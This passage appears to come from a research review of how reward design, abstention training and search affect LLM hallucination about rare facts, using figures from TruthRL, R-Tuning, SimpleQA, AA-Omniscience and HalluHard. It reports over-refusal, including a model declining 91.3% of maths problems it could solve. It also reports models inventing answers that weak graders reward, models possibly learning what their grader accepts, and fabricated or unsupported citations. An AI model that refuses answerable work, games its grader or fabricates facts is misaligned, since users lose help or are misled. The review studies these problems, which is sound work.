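A three-way reward can produce a training signal even when a model never guesses correctly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group with seven invented answers and one "I don't know", the abstention has an advantage of about 2.6, the same as a lone correct answer under a binary reward. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantage would be the same if the gap between the two rewards (Δ) were only 0.1. A small Δ therefore weakens a guarantee about average reward but not the update from such a group.

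If a group also contains correct answers, this reward makes abstention more likely when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, and less likely when the reverse is true. It thus favours answering when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. In Wei and colleagues' training runs, the abstention rate rose steadily in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and fell in groups that also contained a correct answer.

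Training can reinforce abstention only if the model abstains at least once. If it abstains 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight sampled answers contain an abstention, compared with 94% if it abstains 30% of the time. Before training, and without search results, Llama 3.1 8B declined about 15% of the questions in CRAG, a factual benchmark, and Qwen2.5 7B declined about 21%. If each model were equally likely to decline every question, roughly three-quarters or more of groups of eight would contain an abstention. The real share is probably lower, because a model tends to decline some questions repeatedly and others never.

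An earlier stage of training can remove behaviour that a later stage needs to reinforce. When Wei and colleagues used a binary reward instead, abstention on CRAG fell to 0.2% in the Qwen model and to zero in the Llama model. At 0.2%, fewer than 2% of groups of eight responses would contain an abstention, so a developer who then switched to a three-way reward would have few abstentions to reinforce at first.

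Developers can make abstention more common by asking for it in the prompt. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares several reinforcement-learning methods using prompts that explicitly allow the model to abstain. A low starting rate of abstention isn't always a serious obstacle. Before training, the two models in Wang, Yang and colleagues' study gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to only 2.0% and 0.4% of TriviaQA questions, but after training this rose to between 26% and 40%. The signal can grow quickly because each reinforced refusal makes the model more likely to sample another. In one of the models, most of the fall in wrong answers came within the first 40 training steps.

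TriviaQA was also in the training data, along with unanswerable mathematics problems. One of the models already recognised about 41% of these problems as unanswerable before training, so it may have learned to refuse partly from them. The result shows that abstention can spread from a low starting point, but not that it would if nearly every training question were easy.

A reward can also depend on whether the model can answer the question correctly. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and treated the question as outside the model's knowledge if none was correct. One version of their reward gave 1 point for abstaining on those questions. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time by guessing, there is about a 92% chance that at least one of the 256 responses is correct, so this method would usually classify the question as known.

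### When the grader doesn't know the answer

All of these calculations assume that the reward is accurate. The people and models that grade answers may know no more about obscure subjects than the model in training. Suppose a grader recognises a share *g* of invented answers as false and accepts the rest. Under Wei and colleagues' reward, the average score for an invention is

$$(1-g)\times 1 + g \times (-1) = 1-2g$$

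If a grader gives 1 point for an invented answer it misses, −1 for one it catches, and 0 for abstaining, then inventions average 0.6 points when it catches only 20% of them. Training on more questions about rare facts would therefore increase fabrication. Abstaining scores better on average only when the grader catches more than half of inventions.

Kang and colleagues showed that reward models can give high scores to false answers about unfamiliar subjects. Olmo 3's training included a reward of this general type. For open-ended chat, the model Qwen3 32B scored each response between 0 and 1 for quality, without a reference answer. A 32-billion-parameter model can probably detect a false statement about a famous politician, but it is unlikely to detect a wrong birthday for an obscure scientist.

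Preference optimisation can also reinforce invented answers. To build preference pairs for Olmo 3's reasoning model, the developers took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. They filtered the preferred responses by topic and for mentions of other model developers, but within each pair they preferred the larger model's response regardless of which was true. The larger model has learned more facts, so its responses will usually be more accurate. Where neither model has learned the answer, training can still make one invention more likely than another, because a preference pair always produces a learning signal, unlike a group of responses that all receive the same reward.

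Graders can instead look up the answer. For long responses, Wang, Yang and colleagues gave the grading model search results that the model in training couldn't see. But they wrote the prompts for these responses only from questions that the model had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. A question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time would qualify about 8% of the time. Their method also needs source documents about the subject, and obscure subjects have fewer of them.

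Human raters can search too, but they may not find a fact that appears on a single web page, or may not have time to try. Buhl and colleagues list reliable human judgment among the assumptions of their argument. They expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, but not systematic ones. If raters tend to trust dates that are precise and plausible, the resulting mistakes would be systematic.

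### What open training sets contain

The size of the coverage problem depends on τ, and there appears to be no published measurement of τ. Badhe and colleagues state that the data used to train reward models are heavily biased towards head entities, but they don't count how often head and tail entities appear. They also predict that this bias can make models hedge or decline questions about obscure subjects, which is the opposite of what the coverage argument would suggest.

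Open developers publish where their prompts come from. The table shows the prompts used for reinforcement learning in *Tulu 3* (2024) and in the two main versions of Olmo 3, Think (trained to reason at length) and Instruct (trained to answer directly).

| Type of prompt | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 14,973 (50%) | 30,186 (29%) | 38,000 (22%) |
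| Mathematics | 14,973 (50%) | 30,186 (29%) | 64,000 (37%) |
| Programming | 0 | 23,110 (22%) | 20,000 (12%) |
| General chat | 0 | 21,387 (20%) | 49,950 (29%) |
| Total | 29,946 | 104,869 | 171,950 |

In Tülu 3, no reward depended on whether a statement about a person or place was true, so this stage of training covered no rare facts. An instruction-following prompt might mention an obscure person, but the reward depended only on the form of the response, such as whether it met a required length. Earlier stages may have included some rare facts, but the dataset's category names don't show whether they did. About 105,000 of the 939,000 fine-tuning prompts fall under "knowledge recall", but that category contains a collection of older language tasks, scientific-literature tasks and questions about tables. Many of these test reading more than memory.

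Olmo 3's general chat prompts could include questions about rare facts, so chat's share of 20% or 29% is a rough upper limit on the share of such questions. The actual figure is probably much lower. A third of the chat prompts for the Think version are university-level exam questions, and another third come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The rest come from Tülu 3's fine-tuning set.

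Olmo's developers also filtered the prompts taken from Tülu 3 to remove questions that looked too hard. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from another 7-billion-parameter model and dropped the prompt if the answers' average word overlap with the reference answer (F1) was below 0.1. A short question about a fact that this model never recalled would usually be dropped. Using the filter is sensible because it also removes badly written questions, but it would tend to reduce coverage of rare facts.

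Logs of real use might show how often people ask about obscure subjects, but the only entity counts in the Olmo 3 report are of fictional characters. In an intermediate set of 57,819 chat prompts, the character Natsuki appeared 1,284 times and Monika 1,243 times, while all but six characters appeared 60 times or fewer. The developers then limited each character to 10 prompts. A few subjects can thus dominate chat logs, and popularity among chatbot users can differ greatly from popularity on Wikipedia. We can't tell from these counts how often users ask about real people and places.

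Studies of chatbot use generally sort conversations by purpose or topic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which analyses 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, points out that categories broad enough to cover hundreds of millions of conversations are too coarse to show what conversations in a given country contain. Such categories don't distinguish a request for information about a president from one about a village doctor. The participants were also volunteers recruited from people who do paid online work, so even a count of the entities they mentioned might not represent users in general.

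The closest evidence comes from *WildHallucinations*, in which more than half of the names taken from real conversations had no Wikipedia page, so people do ask chatbots about little-known things. But the study counted each name once, no matter how many people asked about it, so it can't show what share of questions are about little-known things. The 5% in the earlier example is still a guess, as is the 0.1% for training prompts.

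### Could one rule cover the whole tail?

The main objection to the coverage argument is that training on other questions could also change how a model answers questions about rare facts. A model uses the same weights for all its answers, so it might learn a general rule to abstain when it is unsure. The relevant figure would then be the share of training prompts that leave the model unsure for any reason, including hard questions about famous subjects.

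Suppose that only 0.1% of prompts are about the tail, but the model is unsure how to answer 5% of all prompts. If one rule governs all of those answers, inventing them all lowers the average reward by 0.05 points, which is 25 times the tolerance of 0.002. To stay within the tolerance, the model can invent answers to at most 4% of the questions it is unsure about, in the tail or elsewhere.

Such a rule needs an internal signal that works for both popular and obscure subjects. Models have signals for unfamiliar names. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examined a related signal, how strongly the model represents the subject internally, and sorted Llama 3 8B's answers by that strength and by whether they were correct. Its results suggest that questions about popular subjects would give a model many chances to learn from this signal.

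| Type of answer | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| False, with a strong representation similar to that of correct answers | 1% | 14% |
| False, with a weak representation | 94% | 34% |

About a third of answers about the most popular subjects were false and had the weak representation that is most common among the least popular subjects. If the signal separated these types of answers perfectly, a rule learned only from popular subjects would prevent about 71% of errors about those subjects and 99% of errors about the least popular ones. Real signals overlap between types, so these figures are upper limits. Still, they suggest that a general rule might work better on rare subjects than on the popular ones it was learned from.

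Training may instead teach a model a narrower rule. Gemma-4-12B, for instance, declined questions about people far more often than questions about cities. If every unanswerable question in a training set were a mathematics problem, a model might learn to check for missing numbers, which would not help it with an unfamiliar name.

If rewards on familiar questions teach a model always to give an answer, that habit may also spread to questions about rare facts, as easily as caution would. Results from Tülu 3 hint at this. Its reinforcement-learning stage rewarded mathematics and instruction following, not factual knowledge. As one would expect, this stage changed accuracy on PopQA by no more than 0.2 percentage points in models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Yet in Huang and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter model made more confident errors after the same stage. The rewards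 apparently changed how the model answered factual questions without changing the facts it had learned.

Low coverage is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fabrication about rare facts. A model trained on questions about famous subjects could learn either to guess or to abstain. To learn to abstain, it needs questions it can't answer and a higher reward for abstaining than for inventing an answer. Filters that remove questions a model always gets wrong make such examples scarcer, whether they are about obscure villages or famous cities.

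## What reduces hallucination on rare facts, and at what cost?

Developers can reduce false statements about rare facts by training a model to decline questions it can't answer correctly, or by letting it look up the answers. Training a model to decline also makes it withhold some correct answers, because no model can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. Search supplies missing facts, but it can also make a model more likely to guess when the search fails.

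### Teaching a model to decline

The simplest method is prompting, which needs no training. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) includes one prompt that shows the model a few example questions, some answered "I don't know", before the real one. Another requires the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after each answer.

Training usually begins by finding out which questions a particular model can't answer. Wei and colleagues tested a method called R-Tuning, which works as follows:

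1. Sample 256 answers to each training question, and treat the question as unknown to the model if none is correct.
2. Replace the reference answer to each unknown question with "I don't know", and leave the other reference answers as they are.
3. Fine-tune the model on the edited set.

In one variant, the model learns to imitate samples of its own reasoning. The developer picks samples that end in "I don't know" for questions the model can't answer, and samples that reach the correct answer for the rest.

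Both methods label the questions once, before training, so the labels can become outdated as the model changes. Reinforcement learning with a three-way reward doesn't need the labels, because it compares answers the model gives during training. When Wei and colleagues added a bonus for abstaining on the questions labelled unknown, the model's score on CRAG (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) fell from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to outdated labels.

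The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B answered CRAG questions from memory after different kinds of training. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 74% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | 100% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 53% |
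| Reinforcement learning, binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 27% |

Fine-tuning only on correct answers made the model stop abstaining, as would be expected from Kang and colleagues' experiments, and made it less accurate. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by 28 percentage points and correct answers by only 1.4. R-Tuning removed far fewer wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 14 points.

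### Does caution spread beyond the training questions?

If a model stopped inventing answers only about the kinds of facts in its training questions, training on one set would do little for another. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG alone, then tested the models on Natural Questions and on two sets, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. These are Llama 3.1 8B's results from memory, before and after training with the three-way reward:

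| Question set | Correct | Wrong | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 43.9% → 43.8% | 49.2% → 30.9% | 88% → 55% |
| HotpotQA | 34.0% → 33.2% | 53.9% → 18.9% | 82% → 28% |
| MuSiQue | 10.5% → 8.2% | 64.7% → 16.0% | 72% → 17% |

The models clearly became more cautious on new questions too, but least on Natural Questions. The same was true of Qwen2.5 7B, whose conditional rate fell from 83% to 33% on Natural Questions and from 83% to 5% on MuSiQue. Most questions in Natural Questions are about a single fact, as is a question about an obscure scientist's birthday. The models may partly have learned to decline questions that look complicated, which would help less with a simple question about an unfamiliar name.

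Wang, Yang and colleagues trained their two models partly on TriviaQA and also tested them on SimpleQA. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered only 2.7% of SimpleQA correctly, so it could recall almost none of the answers. After training, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, and MiMo-7B's fell from 51.1% to 12.4%. Both models became about 7 points more accurate on TriviaQA, but only their tendency to decline carried over to SimpleQA, where neither became more accurate.

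When asked to write about a sample of 100 people from Min and colleagues' biography test, the trained Qwen3-4B also refused about 30% of the requests and the trained MiMo-7B about 20%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also built training questions from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Web text covers far more obscure subjects than a trivia quiz does, so it could bring many of them into training. However, the model was given the source text when it answered these questions, so the questions trained it to read accurately and didn't test its memory. All the factual questions it had to answer from memory came from TriviaQA.

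Neither study breaks down its main results by popularity, so they can't show whether guessing fell as much for obscure entities as for famous ones. SimpleQA comes closest to testing rare facts, since Qwen3-4B knew so few of the answers. Wei and colleagues also selected CRAG questions that almost no training method enabled a model to answer correctly, even with search results. Their model declined 84.5% of these and answered the other 15.5% wrongly, while some of the other models were wrong nearly every time.

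These results weaken the narrow form of the coverage argument, that a model will stop inventing rare facts only if rewards cover those facts. They are compatible with a broader form, that the model needs training questions it can't answer, on any topic. Both training sets had plenty of these because the models were small. Before training, Qwen3-4B got 66% of TriviaQA questions wrong. A much larger model might answer most of the same questions correctly and so have few chances to learn to decline. Neither study trained a model mostly on questions it could already answer.

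Training a model to decline questions it can't answer can also make it decline questions it can. After R-Tuning on CRAG, Llama 3.1 8B declined 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-way reward declined only 2.7% of them and was slightly more accurate than before. Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model something closer to judging what it knows, while R-Tuning taught it to decline almost any question unlike those it was trained on.

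Whether a model admits that it doesn't know can depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the subject. In one experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested the model without the instruction, it scored zero on unanswerable questions. Perhaps the model so rarely abstained without the instruction during training that there were no refusals for the reward to reinforce. A model can therefore decline reliably in a test that includes such an instruction and still invent answers for a user who doesn't give one. Wang, Yang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message.

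### How current models behave

AA-Omniscience is one of the few tests with results for the newest models. Its prompt tells models that they should answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The results therefore show how well models abstain when told to. Models may guess more in ordinary conversation.

The benchmark reports accuracy, the conditional hallucination rate and a net score:

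$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The benchmark that Jackson and colleagues introduced in 2025 deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a correct one, so a model that declined every question would score zero. When the benchmark was introduced, that score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, both at 39%, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and Grok 4 to 64%.

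Scores have since risen sharply. As of November 2026, Artificial Analysis's results page for version 1.1 lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with the highest net score, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48. Gemini 4 Carbon has a conditional hallucination rate of 11%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Its conditional rate follows from these two figures:

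$$\text{wrong} = 68 - 46 = 22\%, \qquad \text{conditional rate} = \frac{22}{100 - 68} \approx 69\%$$

Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%. Similar arithmetic gives Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy. If *c* is the percentage it answered correctly, then 11% of the remaining 100 − *c* were wrong, and

$$c - 0.11(100 - c) = 54$$

so *c* is about 59.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Conditional hallucination rate |
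|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it makes nearly five times as many false statements. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a false statement does. With no penalty for wrong answers, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

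Gemini 4 Argon's 4% doesn't mean that it answers the most questions correctly. Its net score isn't among the three highest, so it is at most 46, which limits the model's accuracy to about 48%. The model must therefore decline, or answer only partly, at least about half of the questions.

When Artificial Analysis made version 1.1 of the test, it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The rise in the best net score from 4.8 to 54 therefore understates the improvement. The improvement probably didn't come from memorising the public questions, since the scores of 86 models on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

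Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, according to the evaluator's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The index includes AA-Omniscience, but the combined score doesn't show how often a model guesses. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that models with high scores on an earlier version of the index could still have high hallucination rates.

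None of this directly measures hallucination about little-known entities. Jackson and colleagues chose difficult professional questions from 42 topics in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. One question is which type of error JavaScript gives when a programmer uses the delete operator on "super.prop". JavaScript is among the most widely discussed programming languages, so only the fact is obscure. The results show that post-training can almost stop a model from guessing about obscure facts like this when the prompt invites it to decline, but they don't show whether it would decline as reliably when asked about a little-known entity, such as a village doctor.

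### Correct answers withheld

A developer can make a model more or less cautious by changing the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining *r*, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three values of *r* and tested it on CRAG with search results. The accuracy column is calculated from their other figures.

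| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and only 1.1 points of correct ones. Raising it again to 0.5 removed 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of correct ones, so about 63% of the answers lost in this step were right. This fits the formula, which predicts that the second increase should affect answers with between a 50% and a 75% chance of being right. The second increase is worthwhile only if a false statement does considerably more harm than a correct one does good.

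Models answer few questions about rare facts correctly, so declining to answer them usually loses few correct answers. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell by 66 percentage points when it declined more often, while its accuracy fell by only 2. But those 2 points were about three-quarters of its correct answers. A more cautious model may therefore decline many of the few obscure questions it could have answered correctly.

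*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that when models replied "unsure", the correct answer was often among the two or three most probable alternatives. The researchers recovered a significant share of the correct answers by blocking "unsure" and similar responses and having the model answer again. Forcing an answer also produces false ones, though. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it gave roughly ten wrong answers for each additional correct one. An answer ranked third may therefore be a good guess rather than something the model could have given reliably.

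Models can also avoid errors by writing less. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' biography test, Qwen3-4B averaged 16.6 statements per reply before training, of which 28.7% had support. The researchers trained one version with a reward based only on the final answer and another with a reward that also checked a summary of its reasoning. Multiplying the number of statements by the share with support shows what a reader would lose:

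| Version of Qwen3-4B | Supported statements per reply | Unsupported statements per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Trained on final answers | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Trained with a check on summarised reasoning | 6.1 | 1.9 |

The first trained version left out most of the unsupported information, but also almost half of the supported information. The second included more supported statements than before, so shorter replies don't always contain less information. Rewarding models for making more statements made their replies longer but less accurate.

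Training a model to decline questions can also affect unrelated abilities. The version of Qwen3-4B trained on final answers fell from 62.5% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while MiMo-7B improved from 49.2% to 66.6%. Wang, Yang and colleagues suspect that their mathematics training data was worse than what Qwen's developer had used, which would mean that learning to abstain did not itself cause the drop.

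Jung and Gonen found that a model that declines to describe invented things may also decline to describe real ones, especially rare ones. This is partly desirable, since a model should decline when it knows nothing about a rare concept. To tell whether a model is too cautious, researchers would have to check how many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models with short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and with questions built from the same templates about real but obscure ones. The real items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models declined questions about the invented items more often and hallucinated more about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that training text contains enough about obscure works to encourage a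 guess, but too little to support a correct answer.

This fits the idea that partly familiar names are the riskiest. It conflicts with Brzezinka's small test, in which Gemma-4-12B refused questions about obscure real athletes at least as often as questions about invented ones. Both results may be right for the models tested. For example, reasoning made GPT-5.2 decline considerably more often, especially on obscure items, but had the opposite effect on DeepSeek's model. A model that rarely hallucinates about invented names may therefore hallucinate more often about rare real ones.

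### What search adds

Declining avoids a false statement but leaves the user without an answer, which search can provide. Supplying a relevant passage helped most with rare facts in the earlier experiments with PopQA and in those by Kandpal and colleagues. Search now works very well on short questions with a single answer. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. That is close to the maximum possible, because about 3% of the test's own answers are thought to be wrong. Without search, GPT-5 answered about half of the questions correctly in Kalai and colleagues' test.

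Search doesn't necessarily make a model more careful about the questions it still can't answer. Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG both from memory and with search results:

| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, from memory | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 74% |
| No extra training, with search results | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 85% |
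| Three-way reward, from memory | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 27% |
| Three-way reward, with search results | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 45% |

Without the extra training, search results raised the share of correct answers by almost 9 points but lowered the share of wrong ones by only 1 point. The model declined to answer half as often and, when it didn't give a correct answer, was more likely to give a wrong one. The same happened with Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, where the share of wrong answers among questions it didn't answer correctly rose from 69% to 75%. On MuSiQue, Llama gave more wrong answers with search results (73.0%) than without them (64.7%). This is probably because a page about the right general subject contains names and dates that look like answers.

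Adding abstention training to search produced the highest accuracy of the four combinations, with fewer than half as many wrong answers as search alone. Search supplies answers to many questions that a model with only abstention training would decline, and abstention training reduces wrong answers when the search results don't contain the answer.

### When the right page is missing

A model that searches Wikipedia may find no article about the most obscure subjects. Fewer than a tenth of the rivers in Wikidata have an English Wikipedia article, and Braslavski and colleagues report that more than half of those articles are "stubs", which Wikipedia's editors have marked as too short or incomplete. Other pages sometimes contain facts that an entity's own article leaves out, so Braslavski and colleagues also collected every Wikipedia page that links to a tail entity.

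A search can also find the wrong page. English Wikipedia has eight rivers called the Colorado, and Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 shared names among rivers with English articles. If a question is about a lesser-known Colorado and the search returns the best-known one, a model that uses the result will give the wrong river's length and source. This error is harder to notice than a made-up answer because it comes with a reference to a real page.

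In Xion and colleagues' tests on unambiguous questions about little-known entities, models with retrieval were highly accurate when they received exactly the right information, but simply retrieving more documents didn't help. Extra documents may include the right one, but they also add irrelevant text. Xion and colleagues conclude that systems need better ways to filter out irrelevant documents.

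### When the model misreads the page

A model can cite the right source for a claim that the source doesn't support. HalluHard tests for this in conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. In the first three subjects, the model must cite a source for each factual statement. Software then looks for the source and checks the statement against it, using the full text where it can. A statement counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that SimpleQA's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

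Each conversation has three questions, and another model playing the user writes the last two. The table shows hallucination rates without and with web search for models older than the current generation. The programming figures are shares of whole responses, not of individual statements.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% |
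| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. It helped most on research and medical questions. With search, however, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming questions.

These rates are much higher than those on SimpleQA partly because the test is stricter. A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so the figures don't mean that 30% or 38% of what the models wrote was false. The checking software also makes mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 statements, its results matched the joint judgment of two human annotators 97% of the time on whether a reference was right and 88% on whether the reference supported the statement. The annotators agreed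 with each other on support 92.5% of the time.

Fan and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure for the research questions. Half of these questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, but the published rates combine both halves.

| Model | Missing or wrong reference | Reference doesn't support the statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
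| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 nearly always cited a real source but often misdescribed it. Fan and colleagues suggest that a paper's title appears on many web pages, while its detailed findings appear only in the full text. A well-known paper can contain facts that are as rare in training text as those about an obscure person. Search doesn't always provide these details, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 may have had more trouble because it cited research papers more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which cited more encyclopedias.

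Early mistakes can also persist through a conversation, because the model's input includes its earlier answers along with each new question. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies. In the three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations continued.

Developers can train models to make only claims that a supplied text supports. Wang, Yang and colleagues used their FineWeb questions for this, giving a reply the main reward only if the text supported every claim in it. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether replies stay within a supplied document, the share of replies with no unsupported claims rose after training from 47% to 82% for Qwen3-4B and from 35% to 82% for MiMo-7B. Both models also made about half as many claims per reply. GPT-OSS-120B graded both the training replies and this test, so part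 of the improvement may come from the models learning what that grader accepts.
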